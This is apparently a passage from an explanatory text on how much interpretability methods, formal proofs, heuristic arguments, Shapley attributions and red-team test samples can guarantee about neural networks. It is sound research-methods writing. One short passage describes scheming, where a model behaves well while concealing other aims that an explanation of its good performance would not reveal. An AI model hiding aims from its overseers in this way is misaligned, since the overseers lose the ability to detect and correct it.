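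Whether the reply works depends on how someone wants to use the explanation. For the earlier model that computes a OR b, an explanation that mentions only b is enough to switch the behaviour on, but not to remove it. Someone who removes b and tests the result will notice that the behaviour can still occur, and can then look for the other component. Uniqueness matters more when nobody can test the result directly, for example when a developer claims that a dangerous behaviour will not return in untested situations.

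Repairs can also do unexpected damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components pass tests of necessity, but that removing one harms performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific, but few of their neurons recur across a task. Neither kind gives an engineer a place to intervene that is both precise and stable.

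Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may differ on the next, and the earlier tests give no reason to prefer either. In physics, by contrast, a proof guarantees that the two forms of mechanics agree wherever both apply. Researchers who rely on one of several equally good circuits usually have no such proof, so they need to test the circuit again for each new use.

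## Guarantees that allow for the unexplained part

A proof can remove the need to keep retesting a circuit if it accounts for the worst the omitted parts could do. Suppose a classifier picks whichever of two answers has the higher score, and the explained part of the network always gives the right answer a lead of 3 points. If researchers can prove from the weights that the rest of the network never lowers that lead by more than 2 points, then the lead is always at least 1 and the classifier is always right, even if nobody knows what the rest of the network is doing.

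### Assuming the worst about the remainder

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls this pessimal ablation. Like ordinary ablation, it replaces the contribution of everything outside the explanation, but with the values that would make the model perform worst.

| Ablation | Replaces the remainder's contribution with | What the result shows |
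|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How the explained part performs without the remainder |
| Average | Its mean over some sample | How the explained part performs when the remainder behaves typically |
| Worst-case | The most harmful value in a range that provably contains the real one | A level that the intact model cannot fall below |

Only worst-case ablation lets us prove a conclusion about the intact model. A score from zero or average ablation can be too high or too low, as with the circuits that outperformed the models they came from.

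The closure assumption also becomes easier to prove, because the remainder can now contain something relevant as long as it can't lower the lead by more than 2 points. A calculation on the weights may be able to establish that limit. But the calculated limit may be so much larger than the true one that it is useless, which researchers call a vacuous bound. If the best provable limit is 5 points, the worst-case lead is −2 and the proof establishes nothing, even if the remainder never actually lowers the lead by more than 0.1.

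### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that they had trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP layers. A computer can run all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs (64⁴), so the proofs can be compared with the true average accuracy, which is 99.92%.

The networks learned a simple mechanism in which the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The part of the network that makes attention depend on a number's position in the list seems to matter little, as does the direct path that bypasses the head and carries the last number to the output.

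Each theorem states that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least *b*. Its proof has two parts:

1. a program C that calculates a number from a network's weights;
2. a mathematical argument that C(M) is no greater than the accuracy of M, for *every* network M of this design.

Running C on a particular network gives *b*. Because the argument covers every network of the design, a mistaken explanation can make the bound low but not false. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out false conclusions from a mistaken explanation.

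Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic C requires. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires none. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that is much shorter than this exhaustive one and gives a much tighter bound than 0%.

The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the network must be right about the list 10, 30, 50, 20 if it is right about every simpler list with the same maximum (50) and the same last number (20), and with the other places filled from 50, 20 and either 10 or 30. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. It also uses the worst order of each list instead of checking every order. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, hence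 the name.

"Sub-cubic" proofs avoid even these three-way combinations by separately working out the worst case for different parts of the network. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
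| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified, its remainder bounded carefully | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified, its remainder bounded crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The correction for shared inputs matters because the worst cases of different parts may not be able to occur together. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the same number. When the number is 1, they contribute 10 and −8, and when it is 2, they contribute 2 and 1. The total is never below 2. But adding the lowest value of each part gives 2 − 8 = −6, which would require the number to be 1 and 2 at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before finding the two minimums, which doubles the proved accuracy.

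The last two rows use the same simplified account of the direct path and differ only in how they bound the remainder, the part that account leaves out. The careful version bounds how much the remainder can change the gap between two answers. The crude version uses only a general measure of the remainder's size, and proves that the network is right on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Although the direct path has almost no effect on the network's accuracy, bounding its remainder poorly makes the whole guarantee worthless.

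### The cost of parts that seem not to matter

When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of attention to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof still has to allow for position, even though this result makes it look irrelevant.

When two numbers differ by 1, the larger one's attention score is normally about 1.24 higher, which gives it 3.4 times as much attention. The contribution from position has an average size of 0.31. If it lowered the larger number's score by that much and raised the smaller one's by the same amount, the lead would fall to 0.62 and the ratio to 1.9. The network usually handles such cases correctly, because the effect of position is rarely at its most harmful when it could cause an error. But a proof that doesn't track the order of the numbers can't use that fact, so it has to count a list as a failure if any order of the same numbers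 might cause an error.

Leaving several small parts unexplained can weaken a bound far more than leaving one, because the bound must allow for the worst combination of their errors. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a single strong pattern accounts for nearly all of that product. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its own strongest pattern, which would have saved computation. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst possible combination of the separate errors was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound trivial.

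*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general formula for how a limit on the error grows from one layer to the next:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Here εₗ is the limit after layer *l*, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and τₗ is the new error the explanation introduces there. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error each layer adds.

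In practice, errors tend to cancel out. If 10,000 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, the magnitude of their sum is typically around 1, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof can use a figure near 1 only if it establishes that the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short, understandable explanation, and they call this the problem of compounding structureless errors.

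### Later compact proofs

A proved bound also gives a way to grade an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, since an accurate one gives a tighter bound and a simple one gives a shorter proof. The results for the four-number task support this. The same proof tended to give tighter bounds for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern in the explanation.

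*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the method to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms for these networks. The paper proposes a third explanation, turns all three into proofs, and finds that the new one gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs. Comparing bounds and proof lengths is a better way to choose an explanation than picking the circuit with the highest faithfulness score. It is not guaranteed to single out one explanation, because two exact explanations, like the two algorithms for XOR, could do equally well.

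For these small networks, people had to write a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

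Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of the total input to a neuron. Penalising such overlaps during training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations almost as well. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. Researchers can therefore shrink the unexplained part by choosing a different explanation, but not yet enough to get a useful bound on this model.

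### Circuits with proved guarantees

Compact proofs concern a model's performance over all its inputs. Another approach proves that a circuit matches the model within a small region around chosen inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply this approach to networks that process images. They put the full network and a candidate circuit side by side in one larger network, then run a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. They remove a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's.

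They offer two guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** The omitted components stay at fixed values, which were zero in the experiments. The circuit matches the network for every image in the region.
- **Patching robustness.** The image stays fixed, and the omitted components can take any values that they would have in the full network on some image in the region. This is worst-case ablation over a limited range of values.

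A region contains every image whose pixels are all within a small distance of the corresponding pixels in a test image. Each circuit in these experiments had to work for three test images. The table compares circuits from the proved search with circuits from an ordinary search that checked only the test images.

| Task | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that match throughout the region | Average size, proved search | Time for proved search |
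|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit from the proved search matches the model throughout its region. The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits stopped matching after tiny changes to the images, not counting the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so the ordinary ones were usually missing just a few components.

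When tested for patching robustness, circuits found with zero or average ablation passed in 33% to 63% of cases. Circuits with a proof of robustness always passed, but some of them explain little because they leave out almost nothing. The average proved circuit for CIFAR-10 kept 65.6 of the network's 72 filters. The guarantee doesn't account for this size, since the circuits without one in the same comparison were about as large.

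### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues also prove how small their circuits are, which requires a definition of "small". They illustrate four definitions with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, and six components:

- v₁ outputs *x₂*.
- v₂ and v₃ both output *x₁*.
- v₄ and v₅ both output *x₁* XOR *x₂*.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel out, so its output is always *x₂*. A circuit is faithful here if it also always outputs *x₂*.

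| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components would break it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component would break it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | {v₁} |

Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself. A researcher who found that removing any one of the three breaks the circuit could wrongly conclude that all three are needed.

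This can happen because adding a component may break a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to {v₁} does. If adding components never breaks faithfulness, a search that tries to remove each component once always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks faithfulness if both kinds of robustness are required together and two conditions hold. The region for the omitted components must include the region for the inputs, and any mixture of component values from different images in that larger region must also be possible for a single image. The second condition is hard to meet, because components that respond to the same part of an image can't normally vary independently.

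When adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks its faithfulness, the hitting-set duality used to search for sufficient reasons also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose a search finds the blocking sets {a} and {b, c} and then stops. Any faithful circuit needs *a* and either *b* or *c*, so it must have at least two components. Blocking sets that the search has not found can raise this minimum but not lower it. An incomplete list can therefore rule out circuits below a certain size without a closure assumption. In some runs on the digit network, the ordinary removal procedure produced a circuit exactly as small as the lower bound found this way, which proves that no smaller circuit meets the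 same guarantee.

### Presuming independence

Heuristic arguments fall between assuming that the unexplained part of a model has no effect and assuming that it has the worst possible effect. Their founding principle, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary (*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, 2024). If someone finds such an argument, the estimate changes.

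*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a post by a former critic of the approach, gives an example from arithmetic. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6. If these properties were independent, 1 number in 24 would have both. The true figure is 1 in 12, because every number in either group is even. Once somebody points this out, we can correct the estimate by presuming independence only among the even numbers. Half of all numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third are divisible by 6, which gives ½ × ½ × ⅓ = 1/12.

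Interpretability researchers already reason like this, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. In one image network, a neuron that detects simple curves feeds another that detects more complex ones. A proof would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the first one's signal. In practice, researchers make the closure assumption by default and presume that no such neuron exists until somebody finds one.

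The Alignment Research Center also applied the approach to the four-number task. Its analysis roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. But unlike a proved lower bound, which can't be too high, an estimate can be wrong in either direction.

To measure how much a heuristic explanation leaves unexplained, the organisation proposes "surprise accounting". Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could equally well have given "false", so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs, takes 1 bit to state and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is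 the negation of the other explains everything, for a total surprise of 23 bits. The first explanation is partial, and the large remaining surprise is a sign that there is more to find. These figures assume that AND and OR gates are equally likely, and the equivalent assumption for a trained network is less clear.

This approach is most attractive for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Checking them separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If one unusual input triggers all three conditions, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times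 higher.

So far, the best evidence comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate approximately how each layer transforms it, tracking averages, correlations and more complex relationships between neurons. For *n* neurons per layer and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and their best method to n/ε², if the number of layers is fixed and ε is small enough. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger when estimating the probability of rarer events.

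Wu and colleagues prove their result for the average error over randomly drawn networks, so an estimate for such a network is probable, with a stated error. Training, however, creates relationships between weights that random networks don't have. Until researchers can show that they have found the relationships that matter, a heuristic estimate for a trained network has no comparable guarantee and is only suggestive.

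### Do worst-case bounds survive at scale?

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs, but it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour being explained. Ruling these out means proving a lack of structure, which is hard. Mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π, for example, but nobody knows how to prove it. The results so far fit this view, since the shorter proofs lose about 30 percentage points on a single-layer network and the crosscoder bounds are already vacuous for a language model with 33 million weights.

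One reply is to verify a large model in pieces. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using features that people can name. For each layer of GPT-2, they prove a limit on how far these stand-ins can depart from the real layer, over a region built from the activations for paraphrases of a sentence. To cover the whole model, they would need to show that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's. They have not yet done so, and at layer 6 the region they can handle is about five times too small.

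Training for verifiability can also tighten loose bounds. The original stand-ins match GPT-2 progressively less closely in later layers. Loose mathematics isn't the only cause, because deliberate attacks also found larger actual errors there. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the worst case in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%. It also shortened the explanation by reducing the number of active features to about 14 per input.

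Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stay among the strongest when someone paraphrases the input. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced by a synonym. A better explanation can't make a fragile model robust, so a guarantee for the whole model may also require retraining it. Developers could retrain it, but an outside auditor assessing a finished model could not. Ladner and Althoff add that a stand-in with a small proved error can still lack a feature for something unsafe, which would then go unnoticed.

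Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve. Verifiers have been improving quickly, but the largest network in their experiments has 72 filters. Faster verifiers also would not enlarge the regions the proofs cover, so a proof about tiny changes to three images still would not cover a fourth image that looks different.

The Alignment Research Center's own answer is to give up worst-case proofs and search thoroughly for structure instead, but such a search may still miss structure that somebody has hidden. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* notes that, with suitable encryption, a program can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well while concealing other aims. An explanation of the model's good performance need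 not mention those aims, because they contribute nothing to that performance. A researcher at the organisation later reported much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, but did not promise that critics would find them comforting.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to deal with hidden structure by watching all of training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can obscure it. The post acknowledges that this is a long way off, since ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

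## Sampled and shortened attributions

Estimating a quantity by sampling requires no insight into a model's structure, and the likely error is easy to calculate. But an explanation can depend on two samples. Software that scores the features of a loan application tests only a sample of feature combinations, because testing them all would take too long. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general also needs a sample of applications. Testing a million combinations on one application would give the auditor very accurate scores for that application, but wouldn't show whether other applications would get similar scores.

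### Estimating one score

A feature's Shapley value, as we saw earlier, averages the change it makes over every order of adding the features. For feature *j* out of *d* features, the formula is:

φⱼ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *j*, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. Most models can't run with features missing, so software fills the gaps with a fixed baseline or with values from other examples.

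The difference in square brackets is called a marginal contribution. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe the basic sampling method, which averages *n* randomly drawn marginal contributions instead of calculating them all. The average is unbiased, which means that it is neither too high nor too low in the long run. If σ is the standard deviation of the marginal contributions, a 95% confidence interval for the score is approximately

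φ̂ⱼ ± 1.96 σ/√n

For the copper rod that was both heated and stressed, heat contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if stress does. Over random orders, its contribution therefore has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. After 400 draws, the estimate for heat would have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many draws.

Now suppose that two features of a loan application have estimated scores of 0.30 and 0.27, each from 400 separate samples with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each score again has a margin of 0.05. The margin for the difference between them is larger, because both estimates can be wrong:

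1.96 × √(0.5²/400 + 0.5²/400) ≈ 0.07

The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.10, so we don't know which feature matters more. To find out how many samples of each feature would settle the order, Goldwasser and Hooker rearrange the same formula:

n = (1.96/0.03)² × (0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 2,100

That is enough only if the new estimates are at least as far apart as the old ones. Even if the true difference is 0.03, the new estimates will be closer together than that about half the time. An 80% chance of settling the order would take about 4,400 samples each. If the true difference is 0.01, the formula gives about 19,000. If the scores are equal, as they are for heat and stress, no number of samples will separate them.

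In practice, people often use far too few samples. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, scored the words in Yelp reviews for a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. They used KernelSHAP, a faster method that estimates all the scores together, and repeated each run with different random seeds. With 200 samples, two runs shared only about one of their top five words on average. With 8,000 samples they shared 3.7, but the time per review rose from 3.5 seconds to about two minutes.

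To save time, Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the scores directly. It takes less than a twentieth of a second and gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it can't reveal its error. Anyone who uses such a model has to compare its predictions with carefully estimated scores.

### Guaranteeing the top of a ranking

People who read attributions usually care more about which few features matter most than about the exact scores. Confirming which features those are can take much less work than estimating every score precisely, because a feature that scores far above or below the rest needs few samples.

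Goldwasser and Hooker offer a test for existing score estimates. It compares the top feature with each of the others, allowing for the possibility that the top feature may rank first partly by luck. If the top feature passes, the test moves on to the second, and so on until a feature fails. The features that passed are in the right order with at least the probability the user chose, such as 95%. The proof assumes that the estimates are independent and roughly normally distributed, with known variances.

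The method was tested on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs each and 50 runs per input. With a 5% chance of error allowed, no input had an error rate above 4%. But the method often confirmed very little. For more than a quarter of the inputs in a dataset of German credit applications, it could not confirm even the top feature. Because these estimates come from random samples, unlike the partial lists of reasons behind formal feature attribution, the software can at least report that the ranking is unsettled.

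Sampling until the ranking passes gives it repeated chances to pass by luck, so an ordinary 5% test used this way will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Goldwasser and Hooker give two solutions. One is a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated. The other discards the samples for any two features it can't separate and draws a larger set. On all five datasets, the stricter test could confirm which five features ranked highest, but with a 10% limit on errors it could not confirm their order on any of them.

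Another option is to tolerate small errors in the ranking. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) counts a feature as good enough for the top *k* if its true score is no more than a small amount ε below the *k*th-highest true score. At each step, the algorithm samples only two features: the one in the current top *k* with the lowest plausible score, and the one outside it with the highest. It stops when the second feature's highest plausible score exceeds the first's lowest by no more than ε. On the German credit data, finding four features with ε = 0.005 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure took about 28,000 runs of the model, compared with 398,000 when every score had to be precise.

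This also deals with ties, which would otherwise keep the algorithm running forever. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) points out that there may be no single correct top *k* when features have equal scores. Goldwasser and Hooker object that a feature that narrowly misses the top *k* is still the wrong feature. The error matters if someone will act on the exact ranking, but probably not if the features are almost equally important.

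### What more samples cannot mend

Some rankings are unstable even without sampling error. In a simulation from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome, and their order by SHAP score flipped about half the time. The experiment used a version of SHAP for decision trees that calculates the scores without sampling feature combinations, so more sampling would not have stabilized the order. Reporting the features as tied would be better.

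A more serious problem is that a perfectly accurate score may not answer the reader's question. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and that an applicant has an income of 1 in some unit, compared with a baseline of 0. Here are two models the lender might have:

- **Model P:** the output equals the income.
- **Model Q:** the output rises by 2 per unit of income up to an income of 0.75, and falls by 2 per unit after that.

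Both models output 0 for the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Since income is the only feature, it must receive the whole difference, so its score is 1 for both models. But a small raise would help the applicant under model P and hurt them under model Q.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen for any input, and for any two ways the model might behave near it. Their theorem has these premises:

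1. The attribution method is complete, in the sense that its scores sum to the full change from the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both of these conditions.
3. The baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about. For a question about small changes in income, the baseline must include some incomes that are not close to the applicant's.
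4. The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions that behave as specified near the input and have a simple bent shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

Given these premises, a model's behavior near the input can be held fixed while the model is changed elsewhere to give the feature any score. A score of 0.3, for example, is compatible with both a model that rises near the input and one that falls. Suppose a rule answers "falling" with probability *h* when the score is 0.3. It is right about the falling model with probability *h* and about the rising one with probability 1 − *h*. Its guaranteed accuracies for the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

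The theorem concerns what a score guarantees across every model in the class, but training might produce only models for which the scores are informative. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they may not carry over to every use, because the networks were small and each image feature was a single pixel.

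The result has several exceptions. If the model is linear, the scores do show how it behaves. The gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in the input, because the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at that input. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, though not on the images.

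The most dependable alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. If we know a limit on how steeply the output can change, any sizeable effect must extend over a range of feature values, and random tests will probably hit that range. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

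SHAP was designed to divide up a difference from a baseline, and it does this correctly, but people often use the scores for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. But a feature can have a score of zero and still matter, for instance if its effects at different values cancel out.

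### Reasons for refusing credit

Many people have received a shortened attribution in a letter from a bank. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants reasons, such as a low credit score or recent missed payments. Kariyappa and colleagues at J.P. Morgan wrote in 2023 that lenders comply by listing the features that counted most against the applicant.

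Such a list can be accurate and still mislead an applicant who treats it as a list of things to fix. Suppose someone falls 120 points short in a simple points system, having lost 40 points for their credit score, 30 for existing debts, 25 for missed payments, 20 for a short credit history and 15 for each of six smaller factors. If the letter lists only the top four reasons, fixing all of them would recover 115 points, and the bank would still refuse the loan. To conclude that fixing the listed reasons is enough, the applicant has to make the closure assumption that the unlisted reasons don't matter. That assumption is false here, even though every score is exact and the model is linear.

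If the model is a neural network, the fourth and fifth reasons may also swap places when the lender reruns the software, and the theorem means that a large negative score for debt doesn't guarantee that paying some of it off would help.

A lender could instead name a change that would have led to approval, such as an income $5,000 higher. The lender can check this claim by running the model, but the claim may not tell the applicant much about other changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if the model could be any continuous function, such explanations are uninformative without an assumption about stability. For example, the model might approve an income $5,000 higher and reject one $6,000 higher.

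### From the inputs tested to the rest

An auditor can check whether an explanation holds more widely by testing it on a random sample of inputs. In the capitals example, 300 random pairs without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If an explanation fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/n, so the upper limit after *n* passes is about 3/n.

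The same arithmetic applies to tests of a model's safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model would pass such a test despite having a given rate of harmful outputs:

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
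| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A perfect result on it is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Kaur also calculates a ceiling on how far a perfect result can shift the odds between two possible rates. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the odds on the higher one are multiplied by

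(0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

which reduces them to about a fourteenth of what they were. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, since the higher one would produce about five on average. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a perfect result multiplies the odds by only 0.77. No way of rescoring or summarising the same answers can raise this ceiling. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, reducing the odds to a tenth would take about 46,000 prompts.

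These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent. Test sets often contain many variations on the same prompt, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others too. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A sample of 300 prompts then provides about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate is closer to 2% than 1%.

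The unit being counted must also be clear. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. If the prompts are a random sample, the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As Kaur notes, the rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the report.

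The limit applies only to the population the sample came from. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users, and found that prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble real attacks, which they are meant to imitate. Still, a random sample of test prompts sets no limit on the failure rate in real use unless someone shows how the test prompts relate to real messages.

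### Attribution graphs and chosen prompts

Hand-picked successes put no limit on a method's failure rate. Suppose one method explains 90% of prompts and another explains 10%. If the inventor of each publishes ten successful examples, the two reports will look equally good. If the ten prompts were chosen at random instead, the weaker method would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of explaining them all.

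Anthropic's attribution graphs are a prominent example of chosen cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they draw a graph whose points are the active features and whose lines are the features' influences on one another. They remove the points and lines that contribute little, and group similar features by hand. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the resulting diagram has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

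A graph of this kind describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. To test the Dallas graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". They fixed the labels and groups before running such tests, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results, but the prompts were still not a random sample.

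Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also call the examples existence proofs, and choosing the prompts is legitimate for that purpose, because one well-tested case is enough to show that the model sometimes works out an intermediate step. It isn't enough to show how often the model does this, and the other prompts may well involve mechanisms that are harder to understand, since the researchers selected cases in which they had learned something.

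The estimate of a quarter is more informative than the examples because it includes the failures. If it had come from 400 random prompts, its 95% confidence interval would be 21% to 29%. But the researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, so no such interval applies. They also report that the model plans rhymes in advance, but they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan the other rhymes or their tools missed the plans.

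Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, acknowledge that nobody could compute a model's output from their attribution graphs without also having the original model. They built the graphs from pieces of the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters. Even a graph for a single prompt leaves out the rule that connects one part to another, and records only how strongly the first influenced the second on that run. Suppose raising an upstream part from 0 to 2 added 4 to a downstream part. The rule could be "double it" or "square it". Raising the upstream part from 0 to 3 would add 6 under the first rule and 9 under the second.

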